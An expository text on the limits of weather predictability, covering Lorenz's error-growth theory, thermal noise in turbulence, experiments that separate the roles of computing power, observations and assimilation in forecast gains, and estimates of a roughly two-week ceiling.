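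Palmer's answer is that having no error is fundamentally different from having a very small one. Mathematicians call this a singular limit. He compares it with biting into an apple that may contain a maggot. The smaller the piece of maggot left in the apple, the more of it you have eaten, but if you find no piece, there may never have been a maggot. Similarly, the range in the illustration stays near 13.5 days however small the error becomes, and is infinite only when the error is exactly zero.

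Real air also has viscosity, which smooths out the smallest motions. Near the ground, eddies much smaller than about half a millimetre die away, so the series of ever smaller eddies eventually stops. Errors below that size should again double at a fixed rate, so better measurements could again extend the forecast. But even if errors in the smallest eddies doubled only once a second, forecasting one minute further ahead would require halving the starting error 60 times, a reduction by a factor of about 10^18. This is so impractical that forecasters effectively still face a fixed limit.

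Palmer wrote in 2024 that it was still an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations have a finite limit on prediction in the strict sense. The question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium problems, which asks whether these equations always have smooth, unique solutions. If one starting state could lead to two solutions, even a perfect analysis would not determine the weather. Bradshaw (2024) suggests that this might happen when something disturbs a flow that is already singular, meaning it contains a point where the equations break down.

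The step-by-step series also falls short of a proof, because it assumes that an error needs about one turn of an eddy to spread to the next size. That assumption is plausible on dimensional grounds but does not follow from the equations. Palmer, Döring and Seregin therefore claim only that simplified models and operational forecasts support the effect when the starting error is small compared with weather systems but still large compared with the eddies that viscosity removes. Forecasters only deal with errors in that range, so the practical case for the limit is much stronger than the mathematical one.

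Small errors seem to spread quickly to large scales on some days, while on others the large-scale flow hardly responds to them. Forecasters can often use ensembles to identify in advance the days when errors will spread quickly.

### Small errors in large weather systems

In the best-known experiment of his 1969 paper, Lorenz put the starting error into nearly the smallest eddies of his model. Durran and Gingrich drew attention to a second experiment in the paper, which put an error of the same absolute size into the largest eddies. The forecast failed just as quickly. Errors spread down to small scales even faster than they spread up, so the large-scale error soon ruined the forecast of the small eddies. The errors in the small eddies then grew upwards as in the first experiment.

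Large eddies contain far more energy than small ones, so an error that completely spoils a small eddy is tiny in comparison with a large one. Durran and Gingrich calculate that an error equal to 100% of the energy at a wavelength of 10 km has the same effect as one equal to 0.2% of the energy at 400 km:

(10 / 400)^(5/3) ≈ 0.002

They apply the same percentage to wind speed, which seems too strict. Energy varies with the square of speed, so an error with 0.2% of the energy corresponds to a wind error of nearly 5%. Even so, a 5% error in the wind of a 400 km wave harms a forecast as much as knowing nothing about features 10 km across. If butterflies all over the world flapped together and disrupted every motion at the 10 cm scale, the equivalent error at 400 km would be about a hundred-billionth of the energy there, far smaller than the real errors at large scales.

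To see whether their simple model resembled real forecasts, they compared it with 100-member ensembles of two snowstorms on the US East Coast in 2010. A US Navy model with a 5 km grid had produced the ensembles. From six hours onwards the error growth was similar, although the simple model tracks only 24 sizes of eddy. Durran and Gingrich then removed parts of the starting error from the simple model:

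- Without any errors at scales below 400 km, the forecast was practically the same from six hours onwards.
- Without any errors at scales above 400 km, errors at a wavelength of 100 km took about three times as long to reach a third of their maximum, or roughly 18 hours instead of 6.

Weather services routinely issue two-day forecasts of features about 10 km across, although Lorenz's calculation suggests that small errors could ruin such features within hours. The usual justification is that mountains and large-scale fronts create many of these features, so a good forecast of the large-scale flow should get them right. Durran and Gingrich reply that the large-scale flow would have to be extremely accurate. In earlier studies they cite, very small differences in it were enough to shift the line between rain and snow.

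Their model has no baroclinic instability and cannot properly describe thunderclouds, so it is least reliable for the largest weather systems and for summer storms. But Durran and Weyn (2016) reached similar conclusions with a much more complete model of thunderstorms and squall lines. *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability* also finds that the growth of large-scale errors controls forecast accuracy when starting errors are as large as those of current forecasts.

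This criticism is about where forecasters should look for improvement today, and it doesn't dispute Lorenz's ceiling. While large-scale errors remain at several percent, observing small features in finer detail barely improves forecasts, but observing large features more accurately can still extend practical predictability. Reaching the ceiling would require reducing errors at all scales, and large-scale errors would have to be much smaller than the butterfly image suggests.

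### Molecular motion as a floor

The random motion of air molecules continually disturbs the flow. This thermal noise is so weak that engineers and meteorologists leave it out of their equations. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) asked whether turbulence could amplify this noise until it affected the largest eddies.

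They took typical values for the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, with eddies up to 1 km across and winds of about 3.4 m/s. When the equations of motion are scaled to these values, the noise term has a strength of about 3 × 10^(−39). No computer can simulate the full equations for such a flow, so they used a shell model, a much simpler system that keeps the exchange of energy between scales but represents each size of eddy by a single complex number. Every run began from exactly the same state and differed only in the random noise.

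The runs still diverged. The noise first affected the smallest eddies, and the disorder then spread to larger and larger ones, as Lorenz had proposed. The resulting spread in wind speeds was 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the noise could have caused directly. Different kinds of noise led to the same final range of outcomes, which did not shrink towards a single value as the simulated flow became more turbulent.

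For eddies larger than about 10 cm, the time until the noise had made the flow unpredictable was

time = 3.4 × ε^(−1/3) × (eddy size)^(2/3)

Here ε is the rate at which turbulence turns kinetic energy into heat. With the researchers' value of 0.04 m²/s³, a 10 cm eddy becomes unpredictable in about 2 seconds, a 100 m eddy in about 3.6 minutes and a 1 km eddy in about 17 minutes. The time is proportional to size to the power 2/3, as in the series for the −5/3 spectrum, so each halving of size again reduces it to 63%. The formula does not apply to cyclones, which are far larger than the turbulence it describes and lie mostly in the −3 range.

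The strength of the noise does not appear in the formula. If errors doubled at a fixed rate, noise a thousand times weaker would extend the forecast by ten doubling times, but here it would add almost nothing. Bandak and colleagues estimate that noise loses its effect only when it is weaker than about exp(−√Re), where Re is the Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent a flow is. With their value of 2.3 × 10^8 for air near the ground, this threshold is below 10^(−6,500), so thermal noise exceeds it by thousands of orders of magnitude.

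If the result holds for real air, even a perfect analysis and a perfect model of the flow would not allow forecasts arbitrarily far ahead. But the evidence comes from a shell model, and the extension to the Navier–Stokes equations is a conjecture. The runs also started from unusually rough states, in which small eddies were already active, because smooth states would have needed time to develop them.

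Lorenz had noted in 1963 that a fluid is strictly a finite collection of molecules that obeys ordinary equations. His assumption of continuity holds for such a system, so a small enough starting error would again allow a forecast of any length. But the starting state would have to include the position and velocity of every molecule in the atmosphere.

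## How much of the gain came from computing power, observations and better methods?

Since 1980 forecasters have gained faster computers, more observations and better methods for modelling the atmosphere and assimilating data. These improved together, so the record of forecast skill alone cannot show how much each contributed. Experiments that change one and hold the others fixed suggest that in the northern hemisphere most of the gain came from better models and assimilation running on faster computers. The weather balloons and surface stations of the 1950s and 1960s already supplied enough information for forecasts about two days longer than anyone could then make. In the southern hemisphere, forecasters needed both satellites and methods that could make good use of their data.

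### The price of a day in computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared temperature forecasts by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) with the capacity of its supercomputers. The average error of NOAA's three-day forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperature fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. For each lead time, the researchers fitted a straight line to the error and the logarithm of computing power:

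| Lead time (days) | Fall in error per tenfold increase in computing (°F) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

R² is the share of the variation in error that the line accounts for. On these lines, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the error by about a third of a degree, but the eighth increase takes ten million times as much additional computing as the first.

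We would expect logarithmic returns if errors double at a fixed rate, but such returns alone are not evidence of chaos. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in chess programs, which gained 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and in programs that play Go or predict the shapes of proteins.

NOAA's computing power grew by 48.2% a year, or about 50-fold per decade, according to Thompson and colleagues. Over a similar period, its forecasts improved at the usual pace of about one day of range per decade. *Improvements in Forecast Skill of the NCEP Production Suite* reports that eight-day forecasts of 500 hPa height by NOAA's forecasting centre, NCEP, became more skilful than its five-day forecasts had been 30 years earlier. Each extra day of range therefore came with about 50 times as much computing.

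The fitted lines give a second estimate that does not depend on the growth rate. At the computing power where the three-day error is 3.0 °F, the four-day error is about 3.4 °F. According to the four-day line, reducing that error to 3.0 °F takes about 15 times as much computing power. By the same calculation, making a five-day forecast as good as the four-day one takes about 40 times as much, and making a seven-day forecast as good as the six-day one takes about 60 times as much. These factors are 1.2 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, close to the first estimate.

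The growth rate is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues also say NOAA's computing grew "nearly a trillion-fold" between 1956 and 2017, but 48.2% a year would give only about 26-billion-fold over 61 years. A trillion-fold would need about 57% a year, or 93-fold per decade. Bauer and colleagues give a similar figure for weather prediction in general, with computing power growing about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, or 100-fold per decade. Each extra day of forecast range has therefore come with somewhere between 50 and 100 times as much computing.

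The estimate of 1.7 orders of magnitude more computing for each day gained assumes that computing produced the whole gain. If new satellites and better methods supplied half a day per decade, the 50-fold growth in computing supplied only the other half, and gaining a whole day from computing alone would take 50 × 50 = 2,500 times as much. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. However, Thompson and colleagues measured the capacity of NOAA's whole system, and the computing behind any one forecast may have grown more slowly, which would lower the estimate.

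### Did computing cause the improvement?

An R² of 0.94 does not mean that computing caused 94% of the improvement, because any two series that move steadily over the same decades will correlate closely. While NOAA's computers grew faster, the number of satellites also grew and researchers rewrote the models. A line fitted to the number of satellite measurements might therefore match the errors about as well as one fitted to computing power.

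In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues report a stricter test, which compares changes from one data point to the next to see whether errors fell most when computing power rose most. For three-day forecasts, errors fell by 0.21 °F per tenfold increase in computing power, with an R² of 0.37. For forecasts of four to seven days, there was no statistically significant effect, and R² was never above 0.08. They point out that the test assumes that new computers improve forecasts at once, whereas modellers need time to make use of them. With only about 20 data points, the test could also easily miss a real effect.

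Thompson and colleagues argue mainly from engineering tests that more computing power caused forecasts to improve. NOAA can test what a computer twice as fast would achieve by giving a calculation two hours to run instead of the usual one. It uses the results when it applies for money to buy the faster machine. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of forecasting systems probably would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power that brought no benefit.

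These tests are good evidence that more computing power improves forecasts, but they measure the benefit only for a model that researchers have already designed to use the extra power. They do not show how much errors would have fallen if NOAA had run its 1972 methods on 2017 computers. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, since they credit the gains to computing together with the algorithm changes needed to use it.

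*Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012) also found that accuracy rose much more slowly than computing power, in the German weather service's forecasts for one to seven days ahead. Halving the remaining error took longer for forecasts further ahead. The study is a useful check from another country, but it also relates one steady trend to another, so it cannot show what caused the improvement.

### Where the computing power goes

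Most of the extra computing power goes into finer grids. Halving the distance between grid points doubles their number both east to west and north to south, so the model has four times as many columns of air. The model must also take shorter time steps, because air crosses a smaller box sooner. If the time step halves as well, the work grows eightfold, the figure Thompson and colleagues use. Doubling the number of vertical levels too would make it sixteenfold.

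ECMWF's grid spacing shrank from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, according to the same paper. By the eightfold rule, a grid 23 times finer takes about 13,000 times as much work. If computing power grew tenfold every five years, it would have grown about 25-million-fold over those 37 years. Finer horizontal grids would account for about four of those seven orders of magnitude, leaving a factor of about 2,000 for more levels, more detailed physics, data assimilation and ensembles. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020) gives a similar account of weather and climate models, in which spatial resolution used most of the added computing and new variables and processes used much of the rest.

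Even a modest refinement of the grid takes much more computation. In January 2010 ECMWF moved from a 25 km grid to a 16 km grid. It then needed 50% more vertical levels to keep vertical detail in proportion, according to ECMWF's *Model cycle 38r2 components and performance*, and added them in June 2013. If the time step shrank in line with the grid, the two changes multiplied the computation by 5.7, which is about four years of growth in computing power.

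Thompson and colleagues estimate that an ensemble adds 50 to 100 times the computing of a single forecast on the same grid, although centres have often reduced this by running the ensemble on a coarser grid. According to Bauer and colleagues, ECMWF's single ten-day forecast in 2015 covered 2 million columns of air in 1,440 time steps, or 2.9 billion column calculations. The centre performed about 40 billion column calculations in all, twice a day, so the single forecast took only about 7% of the computing. In June 2023 ECMWF raised the ensemble to the resolution of the single forecast, which, together with other changes, substantially improved forecast skill.

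Data assimilation also runs the model many times. In 2015 ECMWF's system made about 100 passes through a 12-hour window before the forecast could begin. Forecasters usually credit the gain from four-dimensional variational assimilation to better methods, but it also required a computer fast enough to finish those passes in time.

Modellers would next like a global grid of about 1 km, which could represent large thunderstorms directly. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that such a model, with 200 levels and 100 variables, would need 2,000 times as much computing power. Historically, each extra day of forecast range went with a 50- to 100-fold increase in computing power. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would go with about two more days, provided that observations and methods also kept improving as before. The historical rate may be a poor guide, because a 1 km model would represent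 storms differently. Bauer and colleagues thought it unclear whether such a grid would improve forecasts at all lead times.

Forecast centres could afford past increases in computing power because the cost of each calculation kept falling. If that cost stops falling, 50 times as much computing will cost 50 times as much, and Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow for that reason.

### Old observations in a modern system

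A reanalysis holds computing and methods fixed. If researchers use the same model to forecast from each of its analyses, and the forecasts for later years are better, the cause must be better observations or more predictable weather.

*Observations, assimilation and the improvement of global weather prediction* (Simmons, 2003) describes reforecasts from ERA-40, an earlier ECMWF reanalysis that covers 1957 to 2002. All of them used a 2001 system with a grid of about 125 km. Northern forecasts generally improved over the period, so better observations helped. But even in the earliest years, the anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 until about day 6. The reforecasts from 1958 onwards were considerably better than the forecasts ECMWF issued in 1980, even though it had satellite data by then.

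*Global observations and forecast skill* (Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude, 2005) reported a similar result from another reanalysis. Applying newer models and assimilation to northern observations from 1950 to 1970 extended the useful range of forecasts by about two days, so the old network held information that the forecasters of the time could not extract.

Weather observations increased and improved even though the number of balloon soundings fell. Simmons counted 45,478 soundings in the ERA-40 archive for March 1958 and 36,312 for March 1997. In 1958, weather ships at fixed positions launched balloons over the North Atlantic, and the Soviet network was denser than its successor. Aircraft, buoys and satellites later more than made up for the loss, with large increases in 1973 and 1979.

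The two-day gain from old observations came from both computing and methods, and the grid spacings suggest that methods contributed more. ERA-40's grid was only about 1.7 times finer than ECMWF's in 1979. By the eightfold rule, that takes about five times as much computation, while computing power grew by a factor of thousands between 1980 and 2001. A finer horizontal grid can therefore hardly explain most of ERA-40's advantage over the 1980 forecasts. But ERA-40's 60 vertical levels and more detailed physics also needed computing power, and researchers relied on faster machines to develop and test the newer methods.

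For 2001, ECMWF's regular forecasts were considerably better than the frozen system's, although both used much the same observations. The two systems differed mainly in assimilation and resolution, with the regular system using four-dimensional assimilation and a grid of just under 40 km. The gain therefore came mainly from a better method and about 30 times as much computation in the forecast model, but this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

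A frozen system's scores also vary with how predictable the weather is, so a few years of them are weak evidence about the effect of observations. Among the years Simmons had available, ERA-40's best scores late in the forecast range came from 1981. Thorpe reported that the scores of ERA-Interim, the reanalysis ECMWF produced between ERA-40 and ERA5, dropped between mid-2011 and mid-2012. Nobody had changed that system, so the drop suggests that the atmosphere had become less predictable. It also makes it less likely that failed upgrades caused the apparent pause in ECMWF's progress in those years.

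### Removing observations on purpose

In a data-denial experiment, researchers leave out one kind of observation, rerun the assimilation and see how much worse the forecasts become. Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude did this with the ERA-40 system. For each of four sets of observations they ran 360 seven-day forecasts over the northern winter of 1990–91, always with the same model. The full set gave the benchmark, and the other three gave these results for 500 hPa height:

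| Observations used | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Surface stations, balloons and aircraft, without satellites | Loses about 6 hours | Starts with the error of a 3.5-day forecast |
| Satellites and surface pressure only | Loses about 24 hours | Loses about 12 hours |
| Surface observations only | Starts with the error of a 6-day forecast | Almost no skill |

Removing satellite data shortened the range of useful forecasts in the northern hemisphere by only a quarter of a day. Forecasts over Europe were almost unaffected, perhaps because there were many aircraft reports and because the benefit of better analyses over North America carried downwind. In the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean, forecasts without satellite data were barely useful.

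The northern results also show why one cannot add up the value of different observations. Leaving out satellites set forecasts back 6 hours, and leaving out balloons, aircraft and most surface measurements set them back 24. A forecast using only surface observations, with neither satellites nor balloons and aircraft, started with an error that the full system reached only on day 6, far more than the 30-hour setback the two losses add up to. Balloons and satellites both measure the upper air, so each can largely replace the other, but surface stations cannot replace both. Bengtsson and colleagues think the surface-only result may be somewhat too pessimistic, because they had not adjusted the assimilation system to work with so few observations.

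These numbers do not measure how much today's satellites improve forecasts. When the researchers repeated the experiment for the winter of 2000–01, satellites already mattered slightly more and the older network slightly less. ERA-40 also used three-dimensional assimilation, which gets less information from satellite data than four-dimensional assimilation can.

The kind of measurement matters as well as the amount. In the tropics, a small number of balloons improved wind forecasts as much as all the satellites did, and the two together were clearly better than either alone. Outside the tropics, forecasters can infer much of the wind from the temperature and pressure fields, which satellites measure well. This link is weak near the equator, so forecasts there need direct wind measurements. Bauer and colleagues report that each forecast by the global system of 2015 used only 5–10% of the satellite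 data by volume, which held most of the useful information. A lack of wind observations in the tropics still limited the accuracy of the analysis, and ten times as much data of the same kind would not have filled that gap.

Data-denial experiments also exposed a flaw in the usual way of scoring forecasts. A centre normally checks a forecast against its own later analysis. Where observations are scarce, that analysis is mostly an earlier forecast by the same model, so the check largely compares the model with itself. With no observations at all, every forecast would seem perfect. Bengtsson and colleagues found that, without satellites, southern forecasts looked much better when checked against their own analyses than against the full set of observations. They use this to explain why southern forecasts in the earlier reanalysis seemed more accurate in the 1950s than 20 years later. They also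 conclude that forecasts have probably improved more than the official scores show, because the early scores made forecasts look better than they were.

### How the southern hemisphere caught up

Satellites covered the southern oceans from 1979, but southern forecasts did not catch up with northern ones until after 1999. Much of the delay arose because satellite measurements were hard to use. A satellite instrument records radiation at several wavelengths, and each reading depends on temperature and moisture through a deep layer of air. Many different temperature profiles can produce the same readings, so forecasters cannot derive one reliable profile from the readings alone.

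Variational assimilation avoids this conversion. It calculates what radiation the satellite would have recorded if the trial state were correct, and uses the earlier forecast to fill in details the satellite cannot distinguish. The method needs a fast and accurate calculation of how radiation passes through air. Bauer and colleagues list such calculations among the advances that made satellite data more useful.

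The three-dimensional version makes one correction for each six-hour period, as though all the differences between forecast and observations applied at the same moment. The four-dimensional version, in use at ECMWF since 1997, compares each observation with the model's state at the time of the observation. This suits satellites, which pass over different places throughout the day, whereas most balloons go up at fixed hours. It can also infer wind from the movement of moisture. If a moist patch of air appears further east in a later pass, a model state with the right westerly wind will fit both measurements better than one with the wrong wind.

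Developing the method and putting it into service took more than ten years. Météo-France adopted it in 2000, the UK Met Office in 2004, the Japanese and Canadian services in 2005 and the US Naval Research Laboratory in 2009.

Bauer and colleagues attribute the convergence in forecast skill between the hemispheres to variational assimilation of satellite data. The evidence supports them, but the four-dimensional method seems to have contributed less than ECMWF's history might suggest. Simmons and Hollingsworth (2002) found the rapid southern improvement in forecasts from three global systems, when only ECMWF and Météo-France among the centres listed above had adopted that method. Bengtsson and colleagues used satellite data from 1990–91 with three-dimensional assimilation, and their southern forecasts were still only slightly worse than their northern ones. The satellite data of 1990 therefore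 seem to have contained most of the necessary information years before southern forecasts caught up.

The second result needs some caution, because the researchers scored southern forecasts mainly against their own full analysis, which makes those forecasts look more accurate than they are. Better instruments also contributed. A new satellite sounder, AMSU-A, began supplying data in 1998, just before forecast accuracy in the two hemispheres converged. Simmons and Hollingsworth credit identifiable improvements in data assimilation, models and observations together.

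In another comparison, the observations differ less. ERA-40 and its predecessor, ERA-15, both analysed 1989, but ERA-15 used a method that ECMWF replaced with three-dimensional variational assimilation in 1996. Simmons found that one-day forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere from ERA-40 generally agreed better with balloon measurements than those from ERA-15. Newer methods thus improved forecasts for the same year, although ERA-40 also had a newer model.

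Simmons and Hollingsworth estimated that by 2002 the typical error of ECMWF's analysis of 500 hPa height had fallen well below 10 m, the typical error of a balloon measurement.

### Better models or better starting states?

Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to divide 30 years of progress among the model, data assimilation and the number of observations. They used an extended form of the error equation that Lorenz had fitted to ECMWF forecasts in 1982. Lorenz compared runs of one model, so his equation had no place for the model's own mistakes. The extended version adds a term for them:

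dE/dt = (aE + s) × (1 − E / maximum error)

Here s is the rate at which the model adds error even when it starts from a perfect analysis. With s = 0, the equation is the same as Lorenz's. Researchers can estimate the starting error and s by fitting the curve to the errors at each lead time, and then see which of them fell over the years. To find how much observations contributed, Källén and Magnusson looked at forecasts from ERA-Interim, in which only the observations changed.

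They concluded that model improvements reduced error the most, that better starting states made a large contribution around 2000, and that additional observations mattered less. They warned that they considered only the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics, and that ERA-Interim covers only the satellite era. Their result therefore leaves out the arrival of satellites, which greatly improved forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere.

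Magnusson, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe the 2013 findings differently in *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations*. They say that the model and the starting state had made similar contributions. They also place the fastest progress between 1995 and 2005, when ECMWF introduced variational assimilation and learned to use satellite data better. The two summaries agree that both contributions were large, but the exact split is uncertain. This may be partly because a larger starting error and a larger s both raise the errors of the first few days, so the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other.

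The 2019 paper also reports an experiment to find out whether ECMWF's forecasts were better than NCEP's because of its model or its analysis, the starting state for a forecast. The researchers ran a newer NOAA model from both centres' analyses, on dates five days apart over a full year. To avoid favouring either centre, they checked all the forecasts against analyses from the UK Met Office.

At lead times of five to seven days, the NOAA model did about as well as ECMWF's model when started from ECMWF's analysis, but significantly worse when started from NCEP's. The starting state therefore explained most of the difference between the centres' forecasts of 500 hPa height. ECMWF's model had a 9 km grid and the NOAA model a 13 km grid, so by the eightfold rule ECMWF's needed about three times as much computation, with no clear advantage at that range. The model mattered more for systematic errors,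 such as a tendency to predict heights that are too low everywhere.

This is consistent with the finding that better models drove much of the long-term progress. The experiment compared two centres in 2015 and 2016, when both already had good models. ECMWF's better analysis was also partly a product of its model, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, because assimilation starts from a short forecast by that model. In ERA-40, the model carried most of the information from one analysis to the next. The typical squared change that observations made to the short forecast was at most a tenth of the squared change the model had computed over the preceding six hours.

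Splitting forecast progress between the model and the starting state does not show how much came from computing power, observations or methods, because either can improve for several reasons. A better model may have a finer grid, which requires more computing power, or better formulas for clouds, which require research. A better starting state may come from a new satellite, a new way to use an old satellite, or a model that makes better short forecasts.

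### Why the shares do not add up

Even with perfect experiments, each input's share of the progress would depend on the order in which researchers counted the improvements. Suppose that errors in the starting state alone would give a five-day error of 30 m and that model error alone would give 40 m. If the two are independent, their squares add, so the total is √(30² + 40²) = 50 m. Correcting them would have these effects:

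| Starting state | Model | Five-day error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect | Imperfect | 50 |
| Perfect | Imperfect | 40 |
| Imperfect | Perfect | 30 |
| Perfect | Perfect | 0 |

Perfecting the starting state removes 10 m of error if it is done before perfecting the model and 30 m if it is done after. The starting state's share of the total improvement is therefore 20% or 60%, and the model's share is 80% or 40%, depending on which is perfected first. The two are complements, because improving one increases the gain from improving the other.

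Privé and a co-author found the same effect in an experiment with simulated observations, in which researchers know the true state of the atmosphere because a computer generated it. Errors in the observations substantially reduced medium-range skill when the forecast model was perfect, but did little harm to the forecasts when the model had errors of its own. Testing better instruments with a poor model would therefore show little benefit from them.

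Real upgrades work in a similar way. *Improvements in Forecast Skill of the NCEP Production Suite* explains that centres often have to improve the model before they can benefit fully from better assimilation. If the model's physics does not fit the new starting state, the forecast quickly drifts back towards the model's own typical conditions, and some of the new information is lost. Bauer and colleagues describe how better models also improve assimilation. A more accurate model produces short forecasts closer to the observations, so the assimilation can accept more of them, which improves the next forecast further. For this reason, they consider the separate contributions hard to measure.

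Every step of forecasting needs computing power, which is used to run the model on its grid, repeat runs during assimilation and make satellite readings usable. But the data-denial experiments show that faster computers could not have produced good forecasts for the southern hemisphere without satellites. Even with satellites, good forecasts there had to wait two decades for better methods. An estimate of how much satellites improved southern forecasts would therefore have been much lower in 1990 than in 2002, even though the satellites of 1990 already supplied most of the information that forecasters later learned to use.

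## How far ahead could a nearly perfect forecast see?

Experiments with detailed global models suggest that a nearly perfect forecast of day-to-day weather would stay useful for roughly two weeks, or perhaps 17 days. Today's forecasts are useful for eight to ten days, which leaves about three to five days to gain. The limit is much shorter for small features such as thunderstorms and longer for the largest atmospheric waves. These estimates are less certain than the agreement between experiments suggests, because each experiment measures how fast a model's own forecasts diverge, and the result holds only if the real atmosphere behaves the same way.

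### Where the two-week figure came from

Popular accounts usually credit the two-week limit to Lorenz. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) quotes a climatologist who does so, and *Confronting the unpredictable* (Hosansky, 2019) cites Lorenz's 1969 paper. But *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Charney and other members of a US National Academy of Sciences panel. The panel studied whether a worldwide observing experiment was feasible, and used several early models of the global atmosphere to estimate how far ahead forecasts could reach.

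The panel relied most on a model that Mintz and Arakawa had built at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which small errors doubled in about five days. The panel extrapolated from this to a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. At that rate, an error becomes about seven times as large in two weeks.

The panel's other results varied widely. In one set of runs, the Northern Hemisphere lost all predictability after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on whether the starting error was random, wave-shaped or confined to one area. In Smagorinsky's model, errors grew slowly for 30 days and then doubled every six or seven days. During the slow phase the model's weather nearly repeated itself, which the panel recognised as unrealistic. Smagorinsky concluded in 1969 that the limit was at least three weeks. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks" but was reluctant to name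 a maximum without adding a safety factor.

Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter than five days. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), five days was only an upper limit, because small-scale errors grow fastest and the models of the 1960s could not represent errors smaller than their grid spacing. Lorenz's 1982 estimate was 2.4 days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports doubling times of 33 to 37 hours for several machine-learning weather models, although the measured errors probably include the models' own mistakes.

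With a doubling time of 2.4 days, an error grows sevenfold in less than a week and 57-fold in two weeks. A two-week forecast therefore needs a starting error about an eighth as large as the panel's numbers imply. Starting errors have fallen a great deal since 1966, which has offset some or all of the difference. The figure may therefore be about right, even though the panel's reasoning no longer supports it.

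Shen and colleagues argue that Lorenz's 1969 model cannot establish the two-week limit either. The model consists of 21 linear equations, leaves out baroclinic instability and the loss of energy to friction, and treats the atmosphere as the same everywhere. Its equations are also ill-conditioned, so small changes to the inputs can greatly alter the results. Shen and colleagues compare the limit to Moore's Law, in that both are reasonable extrapolations from limited results rather than laws of physics.

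A related preprint, *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024), also questions the series of shrinking times that theorists add up to get a finite limit. It finds that the times in Lorenz's results do not reliably shrink by the same factor, 2^(−2/3), at each halving of eddy size, and that whether the series has a finite sum depends on how one divides the spectrum into steps. For example, if the wavenumber rises by a fixed amount at each step instead of doubling, the terms shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite.

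One of the journal's referees rejected the second point. In turbulence, the time for one step depends on a power of the eddy's size, so each step must multiply the size by a fixed factor. The referee seems to be right, because an error should not need a full turn of an eddy to reach eddies only 0.1% larger. The first point is more serious. A finite sum is still more plausible physically, but Lorenz's model does not give a reliable value for it.

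### How much room did Lorenz find in 1982?

In his study of ECMWF forecasts, Lorenz also compared how far two runs of the model diverged with the forecasts' actual errors. Since both runs share the model's faults, they diverge about as fast as errors would grow if the model were perfect.

Actual forecast errors grow faster than the differences between runs of the same model because they also include model error. The gap between the two growth rates shows how much range forecasters could gain from a better model alone. Better starting states would add more. But if a model has too little small-scale activity, its runs diverge too slowly, which makes the gap look too large.

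Lorenz's curve implies that a perfect model would stay useful for about 10 days with a starting error of 10 m, and about 12 days with a starting error of 5 m. Simmons and Hollingsworth put the error of ECMWF's analysis well below 10 m by 2002, but single forecasts today are useful for only eight to ten days. Remaining model error probably explains some of the shortfall. Small errors may also grow faster than Lorenz's curve implies.

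### Cutting today's starting error to a tenth

No one can yet measure the atmosphere ten times more accurately, but researchers can simulate the effect. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did this with ECMWF's 9 km model in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They ran ensembles of ten 20-day forecasts from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016.

In the first set of ensembles, the starting states differed by about as much as the uncertainty in ECMWF's real analyses. In the second set, the differences were a tenth as large, so they had 1% of the energy. The researchers added no random changes to the model, so all the divergence came from differences in the starting states. Predictability ends when the differences between the forecasts stop growing.

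| | Today's starting error | One tenth of today's starting error |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between forecasts stop growing | 10–12 days | 14–15 days |
| Anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height falls to 0.6 | About 10 days | 13–15 days |

In early January 2016, a cold surge brought temperatures more than 5 °C below normal to much of northern Europe. ECMWF's model missed it in a forecast made 15 days earlier, at the limit of predictability. When Zhang and colleagues changed the starting state by a tenth of its uncertainty, one run predicted slightly above-normal temperatures in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures in fact stayed near normal.

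The smaller errors took three to four days to reach the size of today's starting errors. After that, the second set of ensembles behaved much like the first had from the start. Zhang and colleagues put the possible gain at three to five days, which their summary gives as "up to 5 days". The same group's earlier abstract, *What are the Ultimate Limits for Multi-scale Weather Predictability?* (2017), gave three to four days at most.

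The returns diminish as the starting error falls. According to Zhang and colleagues, reducing it by about 20% would add one day and halving it would add two. If every further halving also added two days, a tenfold reduction would add 6.6 days, but they found that it would add only three to five. At the historical rate of one day per decade, forecasters would reach this limit in 30 to 50 years, if they could keep reducing the starting error fast enough.

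On the first day of the experiment, the forecasts differed mainly where it was raining. These errors then grew and moved with the storm systems, and by the third day they had reached all parts of the middle latitudes. Some travelled east at 10–15 m/s with individual weather systems, while others moved at 25–30 m/s with groups of waves that carry energy ahead of the storms.

### What would an even smaller error buy?

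To estimate the effect of errors smaller than those in their ensembles, Zhang and colleagues fitted this equation to the results:

dε/dt = (aε + b) × (1 − ε)

Here ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum. The rate a describes how fast errors grow within large weather systems, and b describes how fast errors arrive from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms. Källén and Magnusson used an equation of the same form, but their constant term represented model error. Zhang and colleagues compared runs of a single model, so b cannot represent differences between that model and the real atmosphere.

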